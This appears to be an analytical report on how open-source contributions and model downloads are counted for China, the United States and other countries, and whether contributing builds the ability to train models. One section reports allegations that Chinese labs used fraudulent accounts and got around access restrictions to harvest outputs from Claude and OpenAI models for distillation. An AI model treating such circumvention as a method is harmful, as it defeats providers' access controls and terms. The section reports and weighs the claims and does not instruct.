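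The change probably corrects only part of the error. A Shanghai programmer who uses a VPN and leaves the profile blank may still be counted in the United States. A Chinese student in Boston who never updated a profile that says Beijing may be counted in China. Because the method changed, the 11.0% is not comparable with China's figures in earlier editions. The ranking of countries by software complexity, in which mainland China missed the top twenty, also relied on IP addresses, so VPNs may have lowered China's rank.

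Ant's data have a larger gap, because only 124,351 of the 366,521 developers, about 34%, gave a location that software could read. The national shares are based on these developers, and they apply to the full group only if people in different countries are equally likely to state a location.

If that assumption is wrong, China's true share of developers could be far from the measured 18%. It would be about 30% if Chinese developers give a readable location half as often as everyone else, and about 10% if they give one twice as often.

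The same reasoning shows how large the error must be to change a ranking. American contributions in Ant's data are exactly twice the Chinese ones. The totals would be equal if American developers were twice as likely as Chinese developers to state a location, assuming that those who don't state one contribute as much as those who do. For the AI Index's projects, the factor would have to be nearly three. A factor of three seems unlikely, but a factor of two is possible, since some people are wary of saying where they live and others write it in a form that software can't read.

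### Sites outside the count

Many Chinese programmers publish on the domestic sites Gitee and GitCode, and the AI Index covers neither. Stanford HAI says that China's share is probably too low as a result, and reports that the share has levelled off since 2019. It would also level off if developers were moving to domestic sites, so the trend on GitHub is weak evidence that Chinese open-source work has stopped growing.

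Chen and Jiang put the number of active open-source developers at about 4 million in China and 22.8 million on GitHub worldwide. China's share would be about 17.5% if the two figures were comparable, but the Chinese total may include people who use only Gitee.

Download counts that leave out ModelScope have a similar gap. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that no single source can give the full picture, because anyone can run an open model on their own machines. Including ModelScope would almost certainly raise China's share of downloads, since it mainly serves Chinese users. Leaving it out therefore makes China's lead in downloads look smaller than it is, while leaving out Gitee makes China's lag in code look larger.

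### Headquarters and people

Download counts group models by the country where the organisation that released them has its head office. A model trained in an American company's Paris laboratory would count as American. Lambert and Brand call this an imperfect proxy, and their own list does not always follow the rule. It puts AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, under the United States, and Hugging Face, which has its head office in New York, under Europe. Neither has enough downloads to change the totals much.

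Repackaging distorts the counts more. A download of lmstudio-community's converted copy of a Qwen model isn't counted as Chinese unless the researchers trace the copy back to Alibaba. The 17.1% figure therefore understates the share of downloads that went to models originally trained by Chinese companies.

The location of a model developer's headquarters also does not show who downloads the model. A rising Chinese share could mean that developers in Africa and Latin America are adopting Qwen, or that more Chinese developers are using Hugging Face, and both are probably happening. Hugging Face can see where requests come from, and it reports that people mostly use models from their own region. However, its published shares by country of origin do not separate domestic from foreign use, the distinction most needed to study diffusion across borders.

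### Automatic downloads and the effect of model size

Hugging Face's public download total includes every fetch by automatic software tests, so a test server that downloads a model 200 times a day adds 200 a day, while a bank that downloads it once and uses it for a year adds one. Longpre and colleagues reduce the test server's count to one a day, which still gives it 365 a year against the bank's one. Cloud companies also keep their own copies of popular models, so thousands of their customers may use a model without being counted on Hugging Face.

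Automatic tests tend to use small models because they load quickly. This could inflate China's share of downloads, since Alibaba publishes many small models. Six of its small Qwen3 models had 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as Nvidia, OpenAI, Mistral and three Chinese developers combined.

Lambert and Brand adjust for size with a score they call the Relative Adoption Metric, which compares a model only with others of similar size and at the same age:

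RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

A model's score is D(m, t), its downloads t days after release, divided by C₁₀(b, t), the tenth-highest download count among leading models in the same size class at the same age. There are seven size classes. A score above 1 means the model would have been among the top ten of its size. The score uses the tenth-highest count instead of the average because one very popular model can raise the average roughly tenfold.

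Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 166,000 downloads after a week, against a tenth-place figure of 24,000 for models with 1 to 5 billion weights, so it scored about 7. Among models with 100 to 250 billion weights, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 19 after a week and 20 after 180 days. It had 37.8 million downloads by May 2026, fewer than the 108 million of a tiny Qwen model, but no other model of its size had more than 6.1 million.

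The score compares individual models and gives no national shares, but Lambert and Brand also list the ten most downloaded models in each size class as of 23 May 2026. Adding up those downloads by country gives a rough national comparison.

| Billions of weights | China's share of top-ten downloads (%) | United States' share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| under 1 | 62 | 33 |
| 1 to 5 | 81 | 19 |
| 7 to 9 | 45 | 41 |
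| 10 to 50 | 49 | 43 |
| 50 to 100 | 45 | 55 |
| 100 to 250 | 25 | 48 |
| 250 and over | 79 | 21 |

China leads among the smallest models and the very largest, while the United States leads between 50 and 250 billion weights. If all seven size classes count equally, China averages 55% and the United States 37%, close to the unadjusted shares of 56% and 35%. China's overall lead therefore doesn't depend on automatic downloads of small models. DeepSeek accounts for much of China's lead among the largest models, with 47% of all tracked downloads of models above 250 billion weights.

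The check covers only the top seventy models, and some size classes depend on one or two of them. Without gpt-oss-120b, European models would lead the class from 100 to 250 billion weights. The totals also include every download since release, which favours older models.

### Code and downloads by AI agents

Coding agents add a newer kind of error because they let one person generate a lot of recorded activity. Hugging Face publishes monthly data on the agents that use its site, which have made tens of millions of requests. It reports only each agent's share of those requests, so outsiders can't subtract agents' downloads from a country's total. The data also cover only agents that identify themselves and use Hugging Face's Python library.

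The label that identifies an agent came into use on 3 April 2026, and Hugging Face advises against comparing April with later months. In May, 59.8% of the requests came from agents with no registered name. That helps explain why Claude Code's share seemed to collapse between April and May.

Agents are unlikely to have changed the national download shares much so far. Agents using the library made tens of millions of requests over three months, many of them searches and uploads, while Qwen models received 153.6 million downloads in February alone. This comparison leaves out agents that fetch files without the library, and their number is unknown.

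AI's effect on code counts may already be larger. By the end of 2024, AI wrote a bigger share of new Python functions in the United States than in China, according to the *Science* study of commits. But AI use was associated with only a 3.6% increase in American commits, which is too small to explain why the United States has two or three times China's share of code. Agents have improved greatly since then, and a person can now ask one for a complete program and publish it the same day. This especially affects counts of new repositories, because each repository counts equally however little work went into it. The AI Index's ten-star minimum removes most such projects.

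Stars and issues have the opposite problem, because people who leave the work to an agent have less reason to report a bug or star a project. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an agent chooses a program's software packages and the user never looks at them. Its main example is Tailwind CSS, a popular tool for styling web pages. Tailwind's weekly downloads kept rising, but visits to its documentation fell by about 40% from early 2023, and its creator said revenue had dropped by close to 80%.

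Programmers in a country that adopts agents quickly could therefore publish more repositories while leaving fewer stars and issues. Measures based on issues and pull requests, like Ant's, could show that country falling behind while its output grew. Koren and colleagues don't compare countries, so the size of this effect is unknown, but it should be larger in counts for 2026 and later than in those for 2024 and 2025.

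### Comparisons that survive the errors

The American lead in public AI code on GitHub is fairly certain. It appears in all three code counts, which cover different projects and locate contributors in different ways. It also appears in star counts, with American AI projects having collected 30 million stars by 2025, compared with 9 million for Chinese ones. Only a very uneven pattern of missing locations across countries could reverse it. The lead is less certain across all public code, because nobody has added Gitee and GitCode to the count.

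The finding that China leads in supplying open models can also be trusted, at least since the second half of 2025. The lead appears in downloads, derivatives and tokens, it remains after adjusting for size, and including the missing data from ModelScope would probably widen it. How large the lead is remains much less certain. The narrowest estimate is Longpre and colleagues' 17.1% against 15.8%, and treating the models without a country differently could turn that into an American lead. Anyone who says that Chinese models have "about half" of the market needs to specify which models and which downloads they mean.

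The contrast between China's modest share of code and its large share of model downloads also holds up, because errors in the counts can't easily explain both. Counting the Chinese work on Gitee might close part of the gap in code. But a few companies' releases account for most of China's downloads, with DeepSeek and Qwen making up 14 of its 17.1 percentage points in Longpre and colleagues' count. China can therefore lead in downloads without a matching rise in the number of people who contribute to shared code.

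Changes over time can be trusted only within a single series. The American share of new GitHub repositories fell from 38% in 2010 to 14.4% in 2024 by one method, and the American share of starred AI projects fell from nearly 80% in 2011 to 31.7% in 2025 by another. Both series show a long decline that is too large for VPNs to explain.

The counts are least reliable for small countries. The AI Index chart groups most of them under Europe or the rest of the world. In Longpre and colleagues' count, Singapore and Switzerland each had 0.2% of recent downloads. A single popular release could double either figure in a month, but it would add nothing to the country's share if the developer published it from a personal account.

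## Whether taking part in open source builds the ability to train models

Even perfect counts of open-source contributions would not show whether contributing teaches anyone to train a model. Chinese developers became much more active in open source during the 2010s, and Chinese companies later trained some of the best open models. The contributions may have helped, or both the contributions and the models may have come from something else, such as a large supply of well-trained engineers.

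### How contributing could teach

The usual argument that contributing helps relies on absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognise the value of new information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) introduced the term in *Absorptive Capacity* and argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects.

Part of their evidence came from psychology. In one study they cite, students who knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than students with no programming experience. People who stop practising one kind of problem before mastering it carry little over to the next kind. Learning is therefore cumulative and easiest close to what a person already knows. Juhász and colleagues found the same pattern in how countries move into new software.

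A firm gains little if one engineer follows outside research but no colleague understands the explanation, so its capacity to use that research isn't simply the sum of what its employees know. Firms build this capacity by doing their own research, manufacturing, and sending staff on technical courses. A firm that doesn't invest early may never develop it, because it can't judge later advances in the field.

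If a Chinese lab publishes a better way to divide a training run among chips, engineers who have written that kind of code for PyTorch can probably adapt the method. A team that has only downloaded models may not see why it matters. But private research would prepare a team just as well, so the theory does not imply that a company has to contribute to open source to learn.

### Firms that learn by contributing

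In *Learning by Contributing* (2018), Nagle tested a related idea on firms that pay employees to work on open-source software, which competitors can then use for free. He argued that these firms learn to use the software better because they get feedback from more experienced users. He matched firms that contributed with similar firms that only used the software, and tracked them over time.

The contributing firms got up to 100% more productive value from open-source software than firms that only used it. That figure is the top of the range, not the typical gain. In an earlier conference version of the paper, Nagle put the gain at 11%. Both versions found a gain, but its size is uncertain.

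Matching also can't account for qualities that researchers can't measure. For example, firms with better engineers may both contribute more and use software better. Following the same firm over time removes differences that stay constant, but not the effect of changes such as a new head of engineering who improves everything at once. The study focused on large organisations, according to Changelog, whereas Moonshot and many other AI developers are start-ups.

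A bigger problem with applying this to AI is that Nagle measured how well firms used software, not whether they could build something new. By his argument, a company that fixes faults in vLLM should get better at serving models to customers, which is useful but quite different from training them.

Another of his studies, *Open Source Software and Firm Productivity* (Nagle 2019), suggests that many firms would gain nothing. It found that using free open-source software raised productivity only in firms with complementary capabilities. *Capturing Value From Free Digital Goods*, his account of the research for managers in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports gains for firms that produce information technology and for heavy users of it. Among these, smaller companies gained more, probably because they were short of capital. Open source can therefore benefit companies that are short of money,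 but probably not those without technical staff.

### Project shares and notable models

Stanford HAI publishes two figures that allow a rough test across countries. The first is each area's share of the AI projects on GitHub with at least ten stars, which leaves out work on Chinese sites. The second is the number of notable AI models from each area in 2025. The research group Epoch AI selects the notable models by hand, based on technical advances, historical importance or many citations. A model counts for a country if at least one author of its paper works at an institution there, so one model can count for more than one country.

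The United States had 50 models and a 31.7% share of projects, or about 1.6 models per percentage point.

| Area | Share of starred AI projects, 2025 (%) | Notable models, 2025 | Models per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 31.7 | 50 | 1.6 |
| China | 11.0 | 30 | 2.7 |
| Europe | 24.5 | 2 | 0.08 |
| India | 5.2 | not listed | |
| South Korea | not listed | 5 | |

Taking part in open source is not enough to build the ability to train models. If it were, the rates in the last column would be similar everywhere, but China's is more than 30 times Europe's. Europe would have needed 39 notable models to match the American rate, and no plausible error in counting projects could explain a gap that large.

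The difference between China and the United States is much less certain. The two rates would be equal if Chinese developers had about 70% more starred projects than GitHub shows, which is possible given how many of them use Gitee and GitCode. The web version, Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), has higher model counts, 59 for the United States and 35 for China. These raise the US rate to 1.9 and the Chinese rate to 3.2 but barely change the ratio between them.

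India is missing from the chart of notable models, but the chart covers only selected areas, so India's count may not be zero. India would have needed eight notable models to match the American rate. Yet in data that leave out China, it has 50,460 leading AI authors and inventors, second only to the United States and more than eight times South Korea's 5,960.

South Korea's five models are therefore surprising. Stanford HAI doesn't give the country's share of projects, but it would have to be above 3.2% for South Korea to have made fewer models per project than the United States. LG's research lab made four of the five, so one company's decision to invest explains most of the result.

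Two other differences may matter for India. Only 18.5% of its leading AI authors and inventors have doctorates, compared with 42.5% in South Korea and 42% in the United States. India also had the largest net loss of these people to other countries in 2025. An engineer who learns from open-source work in Bangalore and then joins a lab in California adds to American capability, even if their earlier contributions still count for India.

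Europe has skilled people too. Germany, Britain and France together have about 102,000 leading AI authors and inventors, nearly half the American number. But Europe has fewer companies that pay for very large training runs. Companies working alone made 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, and OpenAI, Google and Alibaba made 42 of them. Some European work is probably also counted as American. Google DeepMind has its head office in London, but Stanford HAI credits Britain with only one notable model.

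The European and Indian figures show that wide participation is not enough to produce leading models, though both places might have done worse without it.

### Researchers, money and chips

China has trained many researchers, which could explain both its open-source contributions and its AI models. In 2024 it produced 17.8% of the world's AI publications, compared with 7.3% for the United States, according to Stanford HAI. China had 41 of that year's 100 most cited AI papers, up from 33 in 2021, while the United States' count fell from 64 to 46.

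Some of the know-how came from abroad. Moonshot's founder, for example, earned a doctorate in Pittsburgh (O'Brien, 2026, *Chinese AI model takes US tech industry by surprise*). But most Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*. It also reports that junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

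Investment is another closely related factor. Alibaba, which can spend heavily on infrastructure, made 11 of China's 30 notable models in 2025. State policy is harder to separate from other factors because it affects universities, companies and chip makers at once. Government institutions produced 25.1% of China's AI publications, about twice their share worldwide. This explains some of the research output, but does not show that the state's plans made the models good.

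Chips don't explain China's rise well, since American export controls have limited its supply, but they help explain why other countries lag. The United States has 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country. Epoch AI argues that the labs with the most compute have made most of the important discoveries, including the scaling laws that relate a model's quality to its size and training data. The shortage affects Chinese labs too. *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* (Krywko, 2026) reports that Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its computing capacity.

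### Copying the outputs of closed models

The most disputed explanation is distillation. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* defines the term, in its current use, as teaching a weaker model with a stronger model's outputs. For example, a lab could send Claude thousands of difficult programming problems and train its own model to reproduce the answers. Many American companies do the same with their own models to make cheaper versions.

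In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it does not sell in China. Anthropic said it had traced the accounts through IP addresses and the technical details of requests. It also said MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Just Security reports that OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions to collect outputs.

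The table sets Anthropic's figures beside the number of notable models each company made in 2025.

| Company | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 2 |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | 3 |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 4 |

Of the three companies, the one accused of the most copying made the fewest notable models. That is too small a sample to prove anything, and the companies may also have used models from OpenAI or others. But the pattern would be surprising if distillation were the main source of their progress.

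Chinese researchers have openly described some of their distillation of American models. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, and AsiaOne carried its findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In 2024, for instance, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. They warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work. The Chinese government encourages distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but it doesn't tell companies in its documents to copy American models.

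An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have caught up. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, including better engineering and data. American agencies issued a joint warning about distillation in September 2026, and China's commerce ministry called the warning groundless, according to Chen and Li (2026), *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times.

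Everyone in this dispute has an interest in the answer. Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports chip controls. It published totals and an outline of its methods but not the underlying logs. The technical arguments are therefore more useful than the official statements.

Lambert's *How distillation is used today* explains that copied outputs help most in supervised fine-tuning, an early stage after the main training run in which a model learns from worked examples. Labs typically use around a million prompts at this stage. They then go through a long process of filtering more data and applying reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and learns from its successes. As labs do more reinforcement learning, the copied examples contribute less to the final performance. The strongest model is also often not the best one to copy.

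Lambert estimates that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would be a small part of one such dataset, while MiniMax's 13 million could fill several. The comparison is rough, because an agent can take dozens of exchanges to work on a single task. Beren (2026) agrees in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that copying gives a model a useful start in reasoning but is far from the main cause of Chinese progress. In *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, Interconnected expects losing access to be a temporary setback, worst for independent labs without the data that companies such as ByteDance collect from their own users.

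Evidence from Europe and India also suggests that distillation mainly helps companies that already have skilled teams and compute, as the idea of absorptive capacity would predict. Companies there can openly buy access to Claude and OpenAI's models, although the terms restrict using the outputs to train competitors. If access to outputs were enough to do what Chinese labs did, these companies could have done it more easily.

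If distillation did help, though, some of the quality of Chinese models came from paid access to closed products, which does not appear in repository data.

### What came first in China

Chinese contributions to open source grew well before strong Chinese models appeared. China's share of active GitHub contributors more than doubled between 2010 and 2021, while its share of starred AI projects has been flat since 2019. DeepSeek's release shook markets in early 2025, and Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads that summer.

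This order fits the idea that contributing built skills that became useful years later. It also fits a simpler account, in which China trained many more programmers, some of whom put code on GitHub while others later went to work at AI companies. China's flat share of public AI projects since 2019 counts against the first account, because the models improved most during that period. However, a steady share of a growing total still means more projects, and the GitHub figures leave out whatever moved to Gitee.

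Evidence about particular companies weighs against the idea that they learn to train models by contributing to open source. Alibaba became the most downloaded developer of open models even though it had openly written almost none of PyTorch's code, by Yue and Nagle's count. It joined the PyTorch Foundation's board only when its models were already leading. Chinese companies seem to have gained most of their experience of training models in private, using open tools that others had written.

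### American companies that build on Chinese models

American and Chinese labs borrow from each other, as Hsiao (2026) pointed out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*. In March 2026 the American code-editor company Cursor released a programming model called Composer 2. Cursor had started from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, as an employee confirmed in The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Moonshot said that Cursor got the model through an authorised partnership (quoted in Willison, 2026).

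Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi, but about three quarters of the compute behind the model went into Cursor's own training, according to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*. On Cursor's own programming test, Composer 2 scored 61.3, up from 44.2 for the company's previous model and slightly above Claude Opus 4.6.

*Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor has since begun to train new models from scratch on SpaceX's hardware. Cursor comes closest to being a company that learned to train models by adapting them. But it gained the experience and access to the chips at about the same time. In April, SpaceX had agreed to either buy Cursor for 60 billion dollars or pay 10 billion for their joint work, so money may explain the change as well as learning does.

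In August, Harvey, a legal AI company in San Francisco, released Tenet, a model it had built on Kimi K3. The work took two months on about 150 Nvidia chips, according to IT之家's *OpenAI投资的美国AI公司转用中国开源模型* (2026). *综述｜中国开放权重模型加速融入全球AI产业链* (吴, 2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, reports that Harvey trained the model on about 1,750 simulated legal tasks. Tenet then completed nearly twice as many broader legal assignments as Kimi K3.

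The same article lists Cognition in the United States and Cosine in Britain among companies that trained Kimi models further for software work. Thinking Machines, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, did the main training run for its model Inkling itself but largely followed the design of DeepSeek V3. It then used Kimi K2.5 and other open models to write examples for the first round of fine-tuning. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that American labs can legally learn from Chinese open models in this way, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid doing the same with their models.

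Adapting Kimi teaches a team a good deal about the later stages of training, which account for a growing share of a model's ability. It gives much less practice in the main training run.

### Running open models on Chinese chips

Open code and technical skill are closely connected in China's work on adapting AI software to its own chips. Most AI software is written for Nvidia's chips, so Huawei and other Chinese chip makers have had to adapt PyTorch and popular models to their hardware. In July 2026 Huawei exhibited a large AI computing system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, which O'Brien described as a sign that China is acquiring the hardware it needs.

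This work probably does build skill, since engineers have to understand both the chip and the library in detail, and PyTorch's maintainers review the engineers' changes. Eight Chinese chip makers had DeepSeek's newest model working on their chips the day it was released, but this shows only that the chips can run a finished model. Training one requires thousands of chips to exchange results for weeks without failing. Huawei still supplies a small but growing share of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Stanford HAI.

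### A study that could separate cause from coincidence

Comparing countries can't settle the question because there are too few of them and they differ in too many ways. A better study would follow several hundred companies and university labs over time and estimate an equation such as:

T(i,t+2) = β₁ × Contrib(i,t) + β₂ × Compute(i,t) + β₃ × Contrib(i,t) × Compute(i,t) + lab effect(i) + year effect(t) + error

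T is the quality of the best model that lab i has trained from scratch two years after year t. Contrib is the lab's accepted work on tools such as PyTorch and vLLM, and Compute is the number of chips it can use. The lab and year effects serve the same purpose as the person and month effects in Yue and Nagle's study of PyTorch. β₁ measures how much contributing adds to T for a lab with no compute, and β₂ measures how much chips add for a lab that contributes nothing. β₃ shows whether contributing helps more when a lab has more chips.

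The equation would still give misleading results if labs contributed more because they were already planning to train a model. To rule this out, researchers would need an event that changed contributions for reasons unrelated to those plans, as the French procurement directive did in Nagle's earlier study. A lottery would be better, in which a research funder might randomly split 400 applicants into four groups of 100 and give one group mentoring in contributing to training tools, one a grant of compute, one both and one neither. After two years, all 400 would train a small model from scratch with the same chips and time limit.

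If the teams with only mentoring did better than those with neither mentoring nor compute, contributing would have built the skill. If mentoring helped only the teams that also had compute, the skill would depend on having chips to practise on, and a country without them would learn little from taking part. The teams need a common task because notable models are too rare to serve as the outcome, with only 95 worldwide in 2025. But success with a small model may not carry over to a training run on thousands of chips, where much of the leading companies' know-how lies.

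## What happened when countries were cut off from open-source platforms

Sanctions, war and censorship have changed who could use open-source sites, on dates that had little to do with any lab's plans. These changes offer a rougher test than randomly assigning access would, but nobody has done that.

Being cut off can mean losing access, when people can no longer open a site or download its files, or losing collaboration, when they can still read the code but can't discuss changes with its authors or get their own work accepted. The country may also build a domestic site or tool as a substitute, and any of these can happen without the others.

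### GitHub's restrictions on Iran, Syria and Crimea

In July 2019 GitHub began restricting accounts in places under broad American sanctions, including Iran, Syria and Crimea. GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) explains that the company based the restrictions on where developers were located or lived, not on their nationality or heritage. Under that rule, an Iranian living in Berlin could keep a full account. In January 2021, GitHub's *Advancing developer freedom* (2021) announced that the American government had licensed the company to offer all its services in Iran, "private and public, free and paid".

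For *The Impact of Sanctions on GitHub Developers and Activities*, Fan, Hovhannisyan and colleagues (2024) collected 156,493 user profiles from four places that GitHub had restricted and four that it had not (Russia, Greece, Kenya and Hong Kong). The table shows the average percentage change in users' yearly contributions. The last row is the plain average of the four unrestricted places.

| | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
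|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran | 41 | 152 | 260 | 690 |
| Syria | 45 | 36 | 67 | 339 |
| Crimea | 76 | 3 | 625 | 22 |
| Cuba | 150 | 141 | 639 | 569 |
| Unrestricted places | 158 | 253 | 418 | 629 |

Iran was 101 points behind the unrestricted places in 2019 and 158 points behind in 2020, the only full year of restriction. In 2021 it was 61 points ahead. This fits the idea that the restriction slowed Iranian developers and the licence helped them. But Iran was already 117 points behind in 2018, and Syria's figure rose fivefold in 2021 although the announcement covered only Iran.

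The averages are also easily skewed by a few users. Iran's total activity can't have grown eightfold in one year, so the figures must be averages of individual users' changes. If one user goes from 2 contributions to 50 and nine others halve theirs, the average is a rise of 195%. Crimea's figures fluctuate for this reason, as they come from only 200 accounts.

Fan and colleagues then tracked 5,743 Iranian accounts that predated the restrictions. Of these, 3,748 contributed both during and after the restrictions. Another 1,947, or 34%, stopped contributing, and almost 96% of those came back after GitHub got its licence.

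The 96% is not very informative, because the researchers had already removed every account without a contribution in 2022, which excluded anyone who gave up for good before then. If there were 2,000 such people, the share who came back would be about 47% and the share who stopped would be 51%. Fan and colleagues also didn't count how many Greek or Kenyan developers went quiet over the same months, so some of the 34% may have been unrelated to sanctions.

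How the 3,748 developers stayed active is equally unclear. Fan and colleagues describe them as finding a way around the restrictions, but GitHub had restricted only certain services, and some developers may have used the ones still available.

The Center for Human Rights in Iran's *U.S. Government, Companies Can Do More to Promote Internet Freedom in Iran* (2021) describes how, with many American services unavailable, Iranians had to rely largely on domestic tools that the state could monitor and censor. Work done on those tools would not appear on GitHub, so GitHub's records can't be used to measure how much work moved to them.

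### Russian developers after the invasion of Ukraine

GitHub did not restrict Russia as a whole after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so Fan and colleagues could use Russia for comparison. Sanctions instead affected particular companies and services. *In War and Peace* (Kula and Treude, 2022) reports that the database company MongoDB stopped selling to Russian customers and that GitHub suspended some Russian accounts.

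Those suspensions also removed some earlier contributions from public view. A maintainer of Quick, a software-testing library, found that pull requests from suspended Russian developers had disappeared. A researcher who collected GitHub's data afterwards would undercount Russian activity before the sanctions and so underestimate how far it fell.

The larger change was that developers left. In *Digital Traces of Brain Drain*, Wachs (2022) rechecked the profiles of about 45,000 developers in June and November 2022. He and his colleagues had located them in February 2021 for their worldwide count. He compared Russia, Belarus and Ukraine with ten nearby countries, from Estonia to Serbia.

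| Status in November 2022 (%) | Russia | Belarus | Ukraine | Ten nearby countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed a new country | 11.1 | 16.8 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| Listed no valid location | 13.2 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Deleted the profile | 3.5 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 2.5 |

About 1,725 of the 15,543 Russian developers listed a new country, compared with the roughly 435 who would have done so at the neighbours' rate. The Russian share rose from 7.4% to 11.1% between June and November, a period that included Russia's partial mobilisation, while the neighbours' share rose by half a percentage point. Fear of conscription may therefore explain some of the departures, but Wachs's data can't separate it from the effects of sanctions or opposition to the war.

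The people who left had been more active than those who stayed, averaging 418 commits over 2019 and 2020 compared with 301. They were also more likely to have worked on a project with someone abroad (43% compared with 24%). They made up 11% of Russia's developers but accounted for a fifth of its collaborations with other countries.

Wachs also tested how much the Russian community depended on the developers who left. He built a network linking any two Russian developers who had worked on the same project, then deleted those who left. The network broke into more pieces than when he deleted the same number of developers at random, which he did 1,000 times.

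Developers who leave Russia can keep working on the same projects from abroad, so the projects may lose nothing even though Russia loses their skills. Some of those skills went to countries that had few of them. Arrivals from Russia and Belarus raised the number of active developers by 94% in Georgia and 42% in Armenia. This migration is the clearest case of capability crossing a border through people rather than files, and it fits Juhász and colleagues' finding that Russia lost software specialities in these years.

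The main weakness is that Wachs relied on the locations people gave in their profiles. A freelancer in Moscow who worries about losing foreign clients might claim to live in Cyprus, and the 13.2% who hid their location may be in Russia or anywhere else. He estimates that between 11% and 30% left.

Commits also record the time zone of the author's computer. Rossi and Zacchiroli (2022), in *Geographic Diversity in Public Code Contributions*, used it together with authors' names to place 2.2 billion commits in 12 world regions. A change of time zone could reveal that someone who hid their location had moved from Moscow to Berlin, but not to Istanbul, which keeps the same time as Moscow. About 22% of commits from the 2020s have a UTC offset of zero, often because of how the software is configured rather than where the author is.

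### The Linux maintainers

In October 2024 Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior developers of the Linux kernel, removed 11 Russians from its list of maintainers. The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, and each maintainer reviews changes to part of it. According to The Record's *Linux creator approves de-listing of several kernel maintainers associated with Russia*, Kroah-Hartman cited only "various compliance requirements", and Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, refused to reverse the decision.

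Bottomley (2024), another kernel maintainer, then apologised on the project's mailing list and set out the rule. Nobody could be a maintainer if their employer was on the US Treasury's list of sanctioned parties, or was owned or controlled by a company on it. A Russian who worked for anyone else could stay. The first removals were too broad, since one of those removed was soon back in the file, according to a reader on LWN's *Comments on "Several Russian developers lose kernel maintainership status"*.

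The 11 kept their access to Linux. Linux Magazine's *Keeping open source open* points out that Russians could still download and use the kernel. Semin, one of the removed maintainers, wrote in *Official statement regarding recent Greg' commit 6e90b675cf942e* that he might still have been able to send in changes, but his motivation to do so as a volunteer had "simply vanished".

The Linux Foundation's *Navigating Global Regulations and Open Source* (2025) explains that American sanctions usually exempt published information, which appears to include source code. If an engineer at a sanctioned chip maker sends in a fix for a memory fault, a maintainer can apparently read it, correct it and accept it. But writing back to suggest a better version could count as providing a service to the chip maker, which is illegal. A driver that makes the company's own chip work with Linux would probably be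 unacceptable however it was sent. Kernel developers refused contributions from an employee of the Russian chip maker Baikal Electronics on similar grounds in 2023.

The foundation acknowledges that the Treasury has given no clear guidance on open source. It also says that the Commerce Department's export-control list, unlike the Treasury's list, does not trigger these limits. This is why Huawei can belong to the PyTorch Foundation despite being on the export-control list.

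The kernel's history records the date of the removal and the names of those removed, but the evidence on its effects is mostly statements by the people involved. Eleven people are too few to noticeably change the commit count of a project with thousands of contributors. A better test would compare how long changes waited for review before and after October 2024, both in the parts of the kernel that the 11 maintained and in the rest of it.

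### China's block on Hugging Face

In China, the country's own government cut off access to Hugging Face. Users there first reported trouble reaching the site in May 2023. Rest of World (2024) dates the block to 7 May, based on data from GFWeb, a research system that tests which sites China's censors block. Service then came back for a time. L-Squared reported in *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC* that the site was out of reach without a VPN by 12 September. Hugging Face confirmed the problem to Matsakis (2023) in *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* and said it could do little about government regulations.

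The Chinese government gave no reason for blocking Hugging Face. The most likely reason is a set of rules on generative AI that took effect in August 2023 and required public AI services to register and follow China's controls on speech. Most models on Hugging Face had not been registered. China has also temporarily blocked GitHub at times, but it has usually remained reachable, probably because so many Chinese programmers need it for their work.

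The block hit students and independent programmers harder because they often lacked the legal VPN access that researchers at companies and universities often had. The authorities had recently confiscated three years of a programmer's salary for using a VPN, which made others cautious. One user of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu predicted that the country would "inevitably be behind" in AI. Xu's *China may stay permanently behind the US in generative AI* also treated the block as a serious handicap.

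Those forecasts were wrong about the leading Chinese companies, whose open models overtook American ones in downloads within two years. Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* lists DeepSeek as the most followed organisation on Hugging Face and Alibaba's Qwen as the fourth. But these companies still had access to the site, so their success doesn't show how they would have managed without it.

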